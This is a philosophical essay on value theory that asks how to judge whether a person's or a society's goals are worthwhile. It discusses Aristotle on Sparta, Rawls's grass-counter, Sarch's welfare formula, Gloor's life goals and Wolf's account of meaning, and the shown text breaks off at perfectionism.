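# Which goals are worthwhile? Criteria of worth and the plurality of values in judging a society's purposes

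## What it means to judge a goal rather than the means to it

Value theory is the part of moral philosophy that studies what is good, and in what way, including which goals are worthwhile. People and societies devote time, effort and resources to some ends rather than others, and an observer can ask how well they achieve an end and whether it is worth achieving. Engineers, economists and auditors have good methods for answering the first question, but the second is about value, and evidence of efficiency does not settle it.

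Many of Aristotle's criticisms of Sparta in *On the Lacedaemonian Constitution, c. 340 BCE* (Ancient History Sourcebook, translated by Benjamin Jowett) are about means. The property laws let the land pass into a few hands, so that a country able to maintain 1,500 cavalry and 30,000 heavy infantry had fewer than 1,000 citizens, and the city "sank under a single defeat". A Spartan lawgiver could accept these criticisms and change the property laws while still aiming to run a military state. But Aristotle also criticizes the goal, agreeing with Plato that the whole constitution served only the virtue of the soldier. He says the Spartans kept their power while they were at war and fell once they had an empire, since they knew nothing of the arts of peace "and had never engaged in any employment higher than war".

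The argument depends on the word "higher". Aristotle concedes that the Spartans were good at war but does not count this in favour of war as a society's purpose. Sparta's fall should not by itself count against that purpose either, because losing an empire is a failure to achieve a goal. If Sparta had won every battle, its citizens would still have lacked the arts of peace, and a critic could still say that they had organised a whole society around too limited a purpose.

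### Final and instrumental goals

People pursue a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Money is the stock example of something good only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) describes how money leads to things like a house in a desirable school district, which leads to an adequate education, and so on until the chain reaches something that is good not just for what it leads to.

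A series of actions can succeed at every step and still be pointless if it never leads to anything worth having for its own sake. The philosopher David Wiggins described a farmer who grows corn to feed hogs, uses the hogs to buy land, and uses the land to grow more corn. Metz (2012), in *The Meaningful and the Worthwhile*, treats the farmer as an indisputable case of meaninglessness. A state does the same on a larger scale when it taxes its provinces to pay for an army and uses the army to conquer more provinces to tax.

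People can also get the order of means and ends wrong. In another of his charges against the Spartans, Aristotle says they saw correctly that virtue wins the goods men compete for, but valued those goods above virtue.

In *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983), Korsgaard warns against confusing whether people value a thing for its own sake (final versus instrumental goods) with whether it has its value in itself or gets it from elsewhere (intrinsic versus extrinsic goodness). Calling a goal final therefore leaves open where its worth comes from. For example, reviving a dying language may be a final goal for people whose grandparents spoke it, although its value depends on their history with it.

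Calling a goal "final" describes how somebody pursues it and leaves open whether it has any worth, while calling it "worthwhile" is a judgment of its worth. A worthwhile goal is a final goal that merits the time, effort and resources it takes. A trivial goal may be harmless and enjoyable but does not merit a central place in a life or a society. Both definitions weigh the goal against what people put into it. Wolf (2010), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, grants that the comfort of a pet goldfish may be worth something, but not enough to justify a woman in building her life around it when she could be doing so much else. A trivial goal can therefore have some worth, and a small pursuit such as a crossword on the train needs no defence.

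### Neighbouring judgements

Four other judgements are easy to mistake for a judgement of worth, and Wolf's examples help to separate them.

A goal is *morally permitted* if a person can pursue it without doing wrong. Someone who can afford to do crosswords all day, every day, wrongs nobody by doing so, but Wolf denies that such a life is meaningful. A goal can also be worthwhile without being permitted. Gauguin neglected his family to paint, and one can condemn the neglect while thinking that the paintings were worth making.

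Whether a goal is worthwhile is also a separate question from whether it is *good for the person* pursuing it. Wolf describes staying up all night to sew a butterfly costume for her daughter. She would be better off asleep, and no duty requires her to get the angle of the wings right. She acts out of love, which she thinks can be a perfectly good reason. But love is not always a good reason. A teenager who signs his trust fund over to a cult may also be acting out of love, for something that does not deserve it.

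Worth is different from enjoyment, though people confuse it with enjoyment most often, perhaps because worthwhile pursuits are so often enjoyable. Nursing a sick friend can be worthwhile through weeks of anxiety and very little pleasure. Eating a ripe peach can give intense pleasure, but it isn't something to organise a life around.

The *importance* of something is how much depends on it. Looking after a frail parent has almost no effect on the wider world, but Wolf resists any account of worth that would exclude it for that reason. A quarrel between two claimants to a throne may lead to thousands of deaths, which makes it very important, even though neither man's ambition is worth a single death.

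Metz explains that "a worthwhile life" is a synonym for "a life worth living", the idea people invoke when they argue about euthanasia or whether to have a child. That is a judgement on a life, not on its goals, so a contented person whose goals are all trivial may have a life well worth living. Meaning, which is Wolf's own subject, requires more than worth. On her account, a life has meaning when a person loves something worthy of love and can do something about it. A conscript or an assembly-line worker may know that the work is valuable and still find no meaning in it.

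### What a criterion of worth has to do

A criterion of worth is a general test that sorts goals into worthwhile and trivial, or ranks them by worth. A satisfactory one would have to meet four requirements:

1. It gives the right verdict in clear cases.
2. It guides judgement in unclear ones.
3. More than one judge can use it.
4. It does not presuppose its own answer.

The popular advice to get involved in something "larger than oneself" fails as a criterion of worth if "larger" means "more valuable", a reading Wolf considers. If one person's life is worth as much as another's, caring for one disabled partner could never qualify, though it is clearly worthwhile. The criterion doesn't help in unclear cases either. Wolf finds it hard to know what it would mean to ask whether philosophy, poetry or basketball is larger than oneself in value.

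Someone has to decide which cases are clear. Wolf follows Aristotle in starting from what everyone, most people or the wise accept. She admits that readers dislike calling other people's pastimes worthless, so she uses the example of Sisyphus, condemned in myth to roll a stone uphill for ever. People disagree even about this case. The philosopher Richard Taylor imagined the gods injecting Sisyphus with a substance that makes him love stone-rolling, and concluded that his existence would then be good. John Rawls's example of a man who counts blades of grass also divides opinion. A clear case is best understood as one on which most people agree after some thought. A persuasive criterion might overturn a few of these verdicts, but if it overturned most of them, there would be little reason to think it was a test of worth.

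More than one person must be able to apply a test of a goal's worth, because otherwise the test only reflects its inventor's taste. The judges need not always agree, but they must be able to examine the same features of a goal and argue about whether it has them. For example, two people can investigate together whether a goal benefits anyone besides the person pursuing it.

Circularity is harder to spot. Suppose we call a goal worthwhile if a sensible person would give years to it. This test is circular if we identify sensible people by whether they choose worthwhile goals. "Worthy of love" would be circular in the same way if Wolf meant it as a criterion, but she does not, and she warns readers that she has neither a theory of objective value nor a "foolproof procedure" for finding out which things have it. Checking a test against clear cases is not circular in this sense, because the judge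 reaches the verdicts on those cases without using the test.

A criterion of worth has to do more than list good things. In his March 1968 *Address at University of Kansas*, published by Robert F. Kennedy Human Rights, Robert Kennedy complained that gross national product leaves out the health of children, the beauty of poetry, the strength of marriages and much else. He said it measures everything "except that which makes life worthwhile." His list is a good reply to anyone who treats output as a society's purpose, but it does not explain why these things belong together or help us decide whether a moon landing or a chess championship belongs with them.

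Some philosophers think that any list of several basic values is unsatisfactory. If pleasure and knowledge are both valuable, they expect some deeper value that the two share to explain why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory treats this expectation as highly controversial, since there may be another kind of explanation, and a theory with a single basic value also has to take that value as its starting point. The objection is weaker than it looks as a reason for believing in only one value, but it is quite strong as a reason for wanting more than a list when a doubtful case comes up.

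A criterion also differs from a procedure for deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) illustrates this with consequentialism, which in one form requires people to maximise good consequences. Someone who thinks about maximising at every moment will often do worse than someone who does not, so a consequentialist can keep the criterion and recommend another way of making decisions. In public life, too, people voting on whether to build a cathedral must first consider whether it is worth building, and the result does not show whether they judged correctly, even if the vote is fair.

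### Four views about worth

*Subjectivism about worth* is the view that a goal is worthwhile because someone wants, enjoys or endorses it. In *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, Korsgaard defines subjectivism more generally as identifying good ends by reference to some psychological state. Her definition therefore includes the various forms of hedonism, the view that pleasure is the good.

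*Relativism* is the view that value judgements are true only relative to a person or a culture. A relativist could say that "conquest is a worthwhile purpose" was true for the Spartans and false for their neighbours, and that there is no further fact about who was right.

*Value monism* is the view that all value reduces to one basic value. A monist who thinks this basic value is pleasure will agree that friendship and knowledge are valuable, but only to the extent that they contribute to pleasure.

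*Value pluralism* is the view that there are several basic values, none reducible to the others. A pluralist can say that knowledge is worth having even when it pleases nobody and leads to nothing else.

These views answer different questions, so a person can hold more than one of them. Subjectivism concerns what gives a goal its worth, and a subjectivist need not be a relativist. She may think it true for everyone that Jones's stamp collection is worth his while because he wants it. Subjectivists can also be pluralists. The economist Amartya Sen points out that if value lies in satisfying desires, different desires might still have different sorts of value.

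Almost everyone accepts that many different things are valuable. Monists and pluralists disagree only about what is basic, and monists claim that all these things owe their value to one source. That claim is harder to defend than it first appears, because what seems to be one value may be several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value pluralism gives the example of "well-being", which may be a single word for pleasure, health, a sense of achievement and other things. A government that declares well-being its only purpose may therefore have several purposes.

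### Why pluralism is not relativism

The existence of many values does not make all purposes equally good, though people sometimes conclude that it does. A pluralist may believe that a society devoted to scholarship and a society devoted to music have both chosen well, and may have no common measure by which to rank them. The same pluralist can say without hesitation that a society devoted to rolling stones up a hill and letting them fall has chosen a worthless purpose, because stone-rolling realises none of the many values.

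The same entry states that pluralism does not entail relativism. Pluralism is a claim about what values there are, and it does not depend on any particular theory about the status of value judgements. Someone could hold both views, for instance by thinking that each culture has several basic values of its own, but they would need a separate argument for relativism.

Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher and historian of ideas, was a pluralist who rejected relativism. In *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), an extract in his own words, he denies that preferring kindness to concentration camps is like preferring coffee with milk to coffee without. He says human values differ but are finite in number, perhaps 74, 122 or 26. These are the values he can pursue while keeping his "human semblance".

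Berlin's claim that the number of values is finite rules out less than it seems to, because a list of 26 values could include cruelty. His condition that a pursuit must leave a person recognisably human excludes the camps, but anyone who relies on that condition needs a way to tell which pursuits violate it.

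## Can a person's own informed choice make a goal worthwhile?

The person who has a goal seems the natural judge of whether it is worthwhile. People usually know better than anyone else what they enjoy and care about, and most would resent a stranger who called their life's ambition trivial. A subjectivist about worth can therefore propose that a goal is worthwhile if the person pursuing it wants it for its own sake.

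As it stands, the criterion is too broad, because people often want things by mistake. Philosophers have corrected it in stages, mostly while studying what makes a life go well for the person living it, which they call welfare or well-being. Welfare and worth can differ, as Wolf's example of the butterfly costume showed, but the same corrections can be applied to both.

### From desire to informed preference

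In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) sets out the simplest theory of welfare based on people's actual desires. It counts only what he calls basic desires, those for something for its own sake. Each satisfied desire adds to a person's welfare and each frustrated one subtracts from it, in proportion to the desire's intensity, and the welfare in a life is the total. A matching criterion of worth would rank goals by how intensely people want them.

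Critics of the theory point to desires that it seems bad to satisfy. A thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Another man knows he needs the dentist but wants to avoid the drill. Heathwood replies that the drink is good for the thirsty man in itself, during the few minutes before he falls ill. But it is bad for him all things considered, because the illness frustrates more desire than the drink satisfies. A theory of actual desires therefore already implies that he is better off not drinking.

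This reply works when a mistake causes the person trouble later in life, but some mistakes never do. Sarch (2009), in *On the Objectivity of Welfare*, imagines a man named Jason who smashes icicles because he believes that icicles hanging from a roof give cancer to the people inside. If Jason comes to care about smashing icicles for its own sake and never learns the truth, no later frustration will count against his project, but anyone judging it would still want to know whether he would continue if he knew the facts.

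Informed preference, meaning what a person would want if he had full information and reasoned clearly, fixes this defect. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, describes two well-known versions. Richard Brandt counted only desires that would survive exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton asked what a person would want himself to want if he were vividly informed about himself and his circumstances and made no reasoning errors. Jason's project would probably fail both tests.

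Informed desires can still compete. A woman who knows all the facts may want to be a surgeon, bring up five children and sail round the world, but not have time for all three. A worthwhile goal has to merit the time and effort it takes, so a criterion of worth must provide a way to compare her desires as well as check each one.

### Rawls's rational plan of life

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) deals with competing desires by judging whole plans of life. On his account, a plan is rational for a person if it is consistent with the principles of rational choice and is the one, among all the plans that meet this condition, that the person would choose with "deliberative rationality".

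Under the principles of rational choice, a person should achieve a given aim with the fewest resources, prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan does and more, and prefer the plan with the better chance of success. By the second principle, a traveller who could do everything in Paris that she wants to do in Rome, and other things besides, should go to Paris. But these principles rarely pick out one plan for a whole life. They leave a group of plans, each better than any plan outside the group, and no way to rank the plans within it.

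The person then has to choose, and deliberative rationality describes the conditions under which his choice counts. Rawls takes the idea from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The person accurately foresees the consequences of each course open to him and fully imagines what each would be like. He reasons without error and knows what he really wants. He does not give any period of his life less weight merely because it is far off. He can also ask where his desires came from, since an aversion that began with some accident in childhood may fade once he sees its origin. But if a desire with an unfortunate history still fits well into his plan, Rawls counts it as rational.

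Planning solves the problem of competing desires because the person weighs their aims against each other and makes some of them central. It also allows for changes in desire. For example, someone who chooses a profession is partly choosing what they will want in ten years.

The test is what a person *would* choose under these conditions, so people don't have to spend their lives planning. Rawls allows that someone might find the right way of life by luck. A contented man may also be wrong about his own good. Even having no regrets doesn't show that his plan was rational, because there may have been a much better one that he never considered.

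As a criterion of worth, the rational plan does well on two of the requirements in the previous section. Several judges can investigate whether somebody's plan depends on a false belief. The test also doesn't presuppose its own answer, because at this stage of his theory Rawls values knowledge only for its help in carrying out plans. But it seems to give the wrong answer in what looks like a clear case.

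### The man who counts blades of grass

Rawls himself imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent, has unusual skills, and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls accepts that "the good for this man is indeed counting blades of grass", or more exactly that his good is a plan in which counting has an especially prominent place.

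Rawls draws this conclusion only if it is the man's nature to enjoy counting grass and no other activity, and if there is no feasible way to change him. Such a man would surprise us, so we should first look for other explanations. Perhaps he is neurotic, acquired an aversion to human company early in life, and counts grass to avoid dealing with people.

These conditions make the criterion less permissive than "whatever you want". If the man were hiding from people, deliberation might reveal that he wanted company and feared it. If he could learn to enjoy other things, a plan that included doing so might well be better for him, since Rawls's principles favour plans that satisfy a wider range of interests. Most real people with a narrow obsession could probably come to enjoy something else.

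A society is even less likely to meet the conditions. It brings up its own children, and Rawls points out that social institutions encourage some plans of life more than others. A society organised around grass-counting could not defend that choice by saying that its members enjoyed nothing else, because the next generation might learn to enjoy many other things if somebody taught them.

### The Aristotelian Principle

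Rawls introduces the grass-counter to show that his definition of a person's good does not depend on his Aristotelian Principle. According to this principle, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more as those abilities become more developed or complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess, and someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic would rather study algebra.

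He makes the idea more exact by arranging activities in chains, each of which uses all the skills of the one before it and some new ones. People tend to climb whatever chains they are on. They stop when the strain of learning outweighs the extra pleasure, or when climbing further would take time and energy from a chain they prefer. This is why people don't make an elaborate ritual of lacing their shoes, although a prisoner with empty days might.

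The result is only a partial order, so many pairs of activities are unranked. Playing the violin and playing chess each require skills that the other does not, so neither ranks above the other. Even chess and checkers may be unranked, since checkers players have to plan around compulsory captures and chess players do not. Rawls thinks a partial order is the best anyone can have without a precise measure of complexity, and he relies on an intuitive notion instead.

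Rawls means the principle as a claim about what motivates people, not as a standard of worth on which chess would be a better thing to devote a life to than checkers. The tendency it describes can be overridden by other inclinations, and he cites the behaviour of children and some of the higher animals as evidence for it. He suggests that natural selection favoured creatures with this tendency, but adds that an evolutionary explanation would not justify it.

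The principle would in any case make a poor standard, because something as worthwhile as sitting with a dying friend may take little skill, while running a protection racket may take a lot. Rawls also supposes that human ingenuity can develop almost any activity into a chain of increasingly complex ones, which would include counting grass. A gifted mathematician could progress from square lawns to irregular ones and then to clever methods of sampling. If botanists found his methods useful, people might stop calling his goal trivial, but they would do so because the methods were useful, not because they were complex.

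The principle does explain why informed choice usually gives familiar results. Rawls lists friendship, meaningful work, the pursuit of knowledge and the making of beautiful things among the human goods, and most people would give these a large place in a rational plan because of their nature. The same test gives a different result for the grass-counter because his nature is different.

### The objection from triviality

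The objection to informed choice as a criterion of worth has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The grass-counter would choose counting with full information and no errors of reasoning, so by this criterion his goal is worthwhile.
2. Counting blades of grass is a trivial goal.
3. Therefore the criterion does not track worth.

The first premise is hard to deny. Bruckner points out that full information would not change the man's choice, because he would only learn what chess or friendship would be like *for him*, and he would enjoy neither. Sarch stipulates in his own version of the case that Greg the Grass-counter would keep his project even if he were fully informed and fully rational and had been through extensive psychotherapy. Greg has no friends, but he is never lonely, bored or in pain, and he leads exactly the life he wants.

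To support the second premise, Sarch says that Greg's pursuit has no significance or lasting impact and that nobody would admire it. He also thinks many parents would wish for a treatment if a genetic test showed that their child was going to have Greg's obsession. But this is weak evidence about the goal itself, since the parents might simply want a child they could share more with.

Sarch's comparison of two icicle smashers is much better evidence. Both men have an equally strong desire to smash icicles, and they succeed equally well. One man's work is dangerous, requires great skill and greatly benefits other people. The other man's work is easy and, as he knows, benefits nobody. Sarch concludes that the first man has the better life. Whether or not that is right about welfare, the first man's goal is surely more worthwhile, and the strength of their desires and their success cannot explain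 the difference. The example does not show which feature matters, because danger, skill and benefit to others all vary together.

Rawls can reply that he was defining a person's good, not the worth of the person's aims. His text supports this reading. He allows that the best plan open to someone may still be a poor one "judged absolutely", although the person has no reason to regret choosing it. Similarly, in a passage that Sarch quotes, Heathwood says that a man who spends his life in crude indulgence may be well off although his life is pathetic and he will achieve nothing. Sarch objects that Heathwood has assumed without argument that achievement and dignity cannot be part of welfare.

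That dispute is about welfare and doesn't have to be settled here. If Rawls and Heathwood are right, informed choice shows what is good for the grass-counter, but not whether his goal is worthwhile. The reply saves Rawls's definition only by giving up any claim that it is a criterion of worth.

A subjectivist about worth therefore has to reject the second premise and deny that the feeling of triviality has any authority. Bruckner describes two philosophers who take this general approach to strange desires. Mark Lukas accepts that satisfying any desire contributes to a person's well-being, and he tries to explain away the intuition that satisfying some desires does not. Sharon Street, writing about reasons for action, argues that intuitions about people with such desires are worthless unless we imagine those people in full depth. When we do, she thinks, we find either that the strange desire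 provides a reason or that we cannot conceive of the person.

Street is right that people who call grass-counting pointless may be imagining how bored they themselves would be on a lawn all day. But her warning applies less well to the icicle smashers. The two men are equally eccentric, so an error in imagining one should also affect how we imagine the other, yet their goals seem to differ in worth.

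Bruckner proposes a test that falls between accepting every desire and requiring full information. He argues that satisfying a desire contributes to a person's well-being if and only if the person could say what he sees in its object, in terms that make it comprehensible to others. A woman who watches the sunset because "The colors are gorgeous" passes, but she would fail if she could say only that she was brought up to do it. A grass-counter might pass by describing the satisfaction of an exact total or the calm of a regular task.

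This is a sensible test of whether a desire is intelligible, but an intelligible desire need not be for something worthwhile. Most people can understand what a gambler sees in a slot machine without thinking that it deserves a central place in his life. Requiring that a goal organise a life does not help either. In *First steps in an axiology of goals*, Dorsey (2011) describes "global projects", which give a person's life a connected story, depend on the person's own actions and decisions, and last for a substantial part of a life. Being a novelist qualifies and going to church every Christmas does not, but a lifetime of counting grass would also meet all of these conditions.

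### Counting worthy desires for more

One compromise is to keep the person's desires but give them more weight when their objects are worthy. Hybrid theories of this kind require both that a thing has objective value and that the person has a favourable attitude to it. *The Missing Desires Objection to Hybrid Theories of Well-Being* explains that they appeal to philosophers because requiring objective value deals with defective desires, while requiring a favourable attitude avoids the conclusion that something is good for a person who is indifferent to it. Wolf's account of meaning has a similar structure, since it involves loving things that are worthy of love.

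Sarch works out the compromise in most detail. He treats a project as a cluster of desires and calculates what it contributes to a person's welfare at a given time:

*contribution = success × importance × worthiness*

Success runs from −1 to +1. Importance depends on how strongly the person holds the main desires in the project, and worthiness can be any positive or negative number. Suppose Greg's project is counting grass, he succeeds completely, and the project has an importance of 50. Without worthiness in the calculation, it contributes 50 to his welfare. If its worthiness is 0.02, it contributes 1.

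The arithmetic implies that the more someone wanted to do something vile, the better off he is for having failed at it. If he fails completely in a project with a worthiness of −2 and an importance of 50, the negative values for failure and worthiness cancel, and he gains 100. Failure may have been good for him, but it is strange that his welfare should rise with the strength of his desire.

A more basic difficulty is how to determine an object's worthiness score. Sarch admits that he does not know exactly what makes one object of desire worthier than another, but he mentions two proposals. The philosopher Robert Adams explains worth as excellence, understood as resemblance to God. The other proposal is that an object is worthy to the extent that an ideal observer would approve of its coming about. Sarch says that both need more work and that any correct account must give Greg's project a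 low score.

So the formula gives the right answer about Greg only because somebody has already judged grass-counting to be trivial. That is acceptable in a theory of welfare, which can take its notion of worth from elsewhere, but it would make a criterion of worth circular. Appealing to an ideal observer leaves the same problem. If the observer approves of things because they are worthy, we still need to know what makes them worthy. If his approval makes them worthy, we have replaced the grass-counter's informed attitude with the observer's, and we need a reason to prefer the observer's.

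Informed preference also matters little once a theory takes a goal's worth into account. Sarch applies his formula to people's actual desires and thinks that correcting them for misinformation would bring no significant advantage. Jason's project scores badly because smashing harmless icicles is not worth much, whatever he would have wanted if he had been better informed.

Sarch finally rejects the formula even as a theory of welfare. He imagines Bill, who has no projects and cares about nothing. Because of a birth defect, Bill still enjoys small things, such as a tingle in the soles of his feet when he walks across a room. The formula gives Bill's life no value, but Sarch thinks these pleasures must count for something.

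### Life goals without an outside standard

A committed subjectivist can respond that the search for worthiness was a mistake. Gloor (2022) takes this position in *The Life-Goals Framework*. He is a moral anti-realist, meaning roughly that he does not believe in moral truths that hold regardless of what people care about. He argues for anti-realism in a nine-post sequence, whose aims he describes in *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022). In his view, what is good for someone has to appeal to that person by their own standards.

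*The Life-Goals Framework* defines a life goal as "a terminal objective toward which someone has successfully adopted an optimizing mindset". A terminal objective is a final goal, and people with an optimizing mindset try to protect it from change, care about it in every part of their lives, and look for better ways to achieve it. Gloor contrasts life goals with "life plans" (not plans in Rawls's sense), which people pursue in a more limited way, usually to satisfy needs such as status or curiosity. A doctor who works hard to save lives on the ward but never thinks about saving them anywhere else has a life plan. Some people have no life goals.

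Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose how to spend a weekend. Someone deciding between skiing and staying at home imagines both and redescribes them until one feels right, so staying at home may go from "warm and cozy" to "lazy and boring". Rawls describes a similar kind of deliberation but assumes for simplicity that each person would settle on a single plan. Gloor thinks a question such as "what would be good for me?" may have several defensible answers even after careful reflection. One person might devote himself to living as long as possible and another to enjoying an ordinary lifespan, without either making a mistake.

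His argument that life goals differ is persuasive. He says that if everyone ought to have the same goal, people's temperaments, experiences and relationships could make no difference to how they should live. But this supports pluralism as much as it supports subjectivism. Someone who believes in objective worth can agree that many goals are worthwhile and that different ones suit different people. His case against an outside standard rests on anti-realism, so a reader who rejects anti-realism has little reason to accept the rest of it.

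Under this framework, a subjectivist can also have reasons for a society to discourage some goals. Gloor thinks a society benefits from discouraging very unusual or extreme life goals, because people whose goals overlap can more easily coordinate and make mutually beneficial bargains. A government could discourage grass-counting for this reason without judging it trivial. However, the same reason would apply equally to an unusual devotion to mathematics, so it does not show whether a goal is worthwhile.

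Gloor calls some life goals "ill-inspired", including those that depend on false beliefs or bad arguments. A harder case is a woman with agoraphobia who builds her life around spending happy moments close to home. He suspects that she adopted this goal to cope and that it isn't what she truly wants, but he finds it difficult to explain what makes an identity unhealthily limiting. He leans heavily towards respecting people's life goals, but he has doubts when people have not thought through the alternatives, especially if a goal causes distress or keeps them from flourishing. In a note, he admits some sympathy for the objection that "flourishing" brings in a moral standard separate from life goals, and says he wants to think about it further. The objection is serious because, if the woman knew all the facts and still endorsed her goal, her own choice would give Gloor no grounds for calling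 it ill-inspired.

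## Standards of worth that do not depend on the person's own attitude

If a well-informed woman can endorse a goal that still seems too small for her, a goal's worth must depend on more than her endorsement. Wolf adds a standard outside the person but still requires the person's feelings. She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on the attraction.

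Subjective attraction is love, excitement or absorption, the opposite of boredom and alienation. An object is objectively attractive if it merits that response, whatever the person thinks of it. Wolf also requires the two to be connected. Suppose the contented Sisyphus's stone-rolling scares away vultures that would otherwise spread disease in a nearby community, and he neither knows nor cares. He is fulfilled and does some good, but the good he does is not what fulfils him, so Wolf doubts that it makes his life any more meaningful.

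Of the two, only objective attractiveness could be a criterion of worth, because a goal can be worthwhile even when the person pursuing it finds no meaning in it.

### Wolf's test cases

Richard Taylor thought the gods would improve Sisyphus's existence by giving him a drug that made him love rolling his stone. Wolf thinks that being fulfilled by an activity, unlike enjoying a day on the beach, involves seeing it as good. So the drug must either make Sisyphus see something good in stone-rolling that isn't there, or dull his mind until he no longer notices that the work is futile. In both cases, she thinks, he is worse off in at least one respect.

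This describes well how the case strikes people who already think stone-rolling is worthless, but it will not persuade anyone else. Taylor could reply that the drug changed Sisyphus's tastes, much as people come to like olives, and that there was no fact about the worth of stone-rolling for him to get wrong.

Wolf's other cases are closer to ordinary life: a man who lives to copy *War and Peace* by hand, a woman whose world revolves around her pet goldfish, and someone who solves Sudoku puzzles all day. All of them are fulfilled, but Wolf thinks their projects are an inadequate basis for a meaningful life, and she tries to work out which features are missing.

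### Usefulness and difficulty

Most of these projects look useless, so Wolf suggests that being useful counts in an activity's favour. But usefulness would exclude too much as a criterion of worth. She thinks creating art, adding to knowledge and preserving a place of natural beauty are valuable even when they don't obviously improve human or animal welfare. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes was worth finding long before anyone used primes to encrypt messages.

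A standard of usefulness also counts too many goals as worthwhile, because a thing is useful for some further purpose, which may be trivial. For example, a craftsman who spends his life making ornamental castles for goldfish bowls is useful to goldfish keepers.

Sisyphus raises a different problem because he scares off the vultures by accident. Smuts, in *The Good Cause Account of the Meaning of Life*, holds that a life is meaningful to the extent that it promotes the good, even if the person neither intends nor knows about the good effects. On this view, scaring off the vultures gives Sisyphus's life meaning. That may be a reasonable way to assess what a life contributed, but it is a poor way to assess a goal, because Sisyphus's goal is only to push the stone, and he would keep pushing it if the vultures left.

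Wolf also suggests that an activity becomes a better source of meaning as it becomes more challenging or gives a person more opportunity to develop her powers. This explains why writing a novel seems better than copying one. But a hard Sudoku is also challenging, and so is long-distance spitting, which Wolf contrasts with valuable projects such as making art. People can also make a task harder at will without making it more worthwhile, as the copyist would if he started writing with his left hand.

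Judging goals by their difficulty also excludes worthwhile goals that take little skill, such as sitting with a dying friend. The Aristotelian Principle is a poor standard of worth for the same reason.

These examples show that neither usefulness nor difficulty can serve as a general test of worth. Accepting any goal that is either useful or difficult wouldn't help, since that would admit both the goldfish castles and the spitting. The examples don't refute Wolf, who offers usefulness and difficulty as features that count in favour of an activity.

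### Value outside the person

Wolf prefers to say that a project must have a value whose source lies outside the person. She distinguishes two ways this can be true. First, the project can be good for someone or something else, as helping a friend is, whereas eating fine chocolates is good only for the eater. Second, the standard for judging its value can be independent of the person's own attitude, so that people can overrate or underrate what they do. Someone on drugs may find it fascinating to count bathroom tiles, and Tolstoy went through a period when he could see no value in his own writing.

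A criterion of worth is supposed to supply an independent standard of judgement, so requiring such a standard does not tell us what it is. Asking who benefits is more informative, and several judges can investigate that question together.

Unfortunately, the goldfish keeper passes this test, since the fish benefits from food and clean water. The copyist may pass too, because the world gains another copy of a masterpiece. Wolf herself raises a further problem. Suppose a spectator enjoyed watching Sisyphus, or all the neighbours worried about the goldfish. If that made a difference, it would be puzzling why a second person's pleasure could give a project a kind of value that the first person's could not. If it made no difference, Wolf would have to say more about what outside value is.

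The test also excludes goals that mainly benefit the person pursuing them. A man who spends two years learning to speak again after a stroke has a worthwhile goal, even if nobody else gains much from it. Wolf accepts that looking after oneself is worthwhile, but denies that it contributes to *meaning*. In her view, meaning depends on whether a life has a point from an outside view, in which one's own existence has no special status. She may be right about meaning, but accepting that looking after oneself is worthwhile implies that a goal does not need outside value to have worth.

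Athletes are another difficulty. Wolf includes runners among the people whose efforts to excel are valuable, although it is hard to say who benefits when a runner improves her time by a second. Wolf can reply that an excellent performance has value without benefiting anyone in particular. But this changes the test from who benefits to whether the goal realises something of independent value, and only someone who already knows which things have independent value can apply the new test.

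In a case from Thomas, *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, two scientists, Andy and Beth, compete for a grant that only one of them can have. Either would use it to cure cancer, but Beth's cure would be cheaper and more effective. Andy still wants the grant for himself because he wants a meaningful life. Thomas uses the case to argue that the desire for a meaningful life is self-interested. The case also shows why it matters how we state a goal, since curing cancer is easily confused with being the one who cures it. Curing cancer has enormous value for other people, but being the one who does it has no extra value for the patients, who in this case would be worse off if Andy got his wish.

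### Value in proportion to effort

Wolf recognizes that her condition about outside value may be too weak, so she suggests weighing a project's value against the time and energy it takes, as she does with the goldfish. The extra copy of *War and Peace* may likewise have some value, but not enough to justify a man spending his whole life on it. This is the most promising of her suggestions because it explains why it is fine to keep a goldfish but a serious mistake to devote one's life to it.

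Proportion makes a project's worth depend on the available alternatives, because a person who spends ten years on it gives up whatever else she could have done in that time. Economists call this the opportunity cost. A gifted novelist who spends ten years copying *War and Peace* may give up several novels of her own, while a prisoner in solitary confinement with one book and a supply of paper gives up almost nothing. Their copies are equally valuable, but making one may be worth the prisoner's time and not the novelist's.

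It can be true for everyone that copying is a reasonable use of the prisoner's years and a waste of the novelist's, so this is not relativism. The same reasoning applies to societies. A town that spends a tenth of its income on a cathedral gives up far more during a famine than after a run of good harvests, so whether the cathedral is worth the expense can change while the plans stay the same.

However, if we judge goals only by comparing them with the alternatives, we wrongly count Sisyphus's stone-rolling as worthwhile. The gods have left him nothing else to do, so pushing the stone doesn't keep him from anything better. To exclude stone-rolling, we have to add that a goal must also have some value of its own.

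Requiring a worthwhile goal to be at least as valuable as every alternative would also exclude goals that are plainly worthwhile. A woman who spends ten years caring for her frail father might instead have run a clinic that treated thousands. Wolf rejects this requirement because she thinks a person can be justified in acting for someone she loves even when another action would do more good. A goal therefore only needs to be valuable enough, though Wolf does not say how much is enough.

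A judge also can't use proportion to work out how valuable a goal is, because comparing the goal's value with what the person gives up requires an estimate of both.

### Perfectionism and the value of games

Perfectionism is the view that goals have worth when they develop or exercise human excellences. The entry on perfectionism in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021) distinguishes a broad form, which only lists objective goods such as knowledge, virtue and the achievement of difficult goals, from a narrower form, which grounds those goods in human nature. Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) gives knowledge, achievement and deep personal relations as examples of goods in the broad sense.

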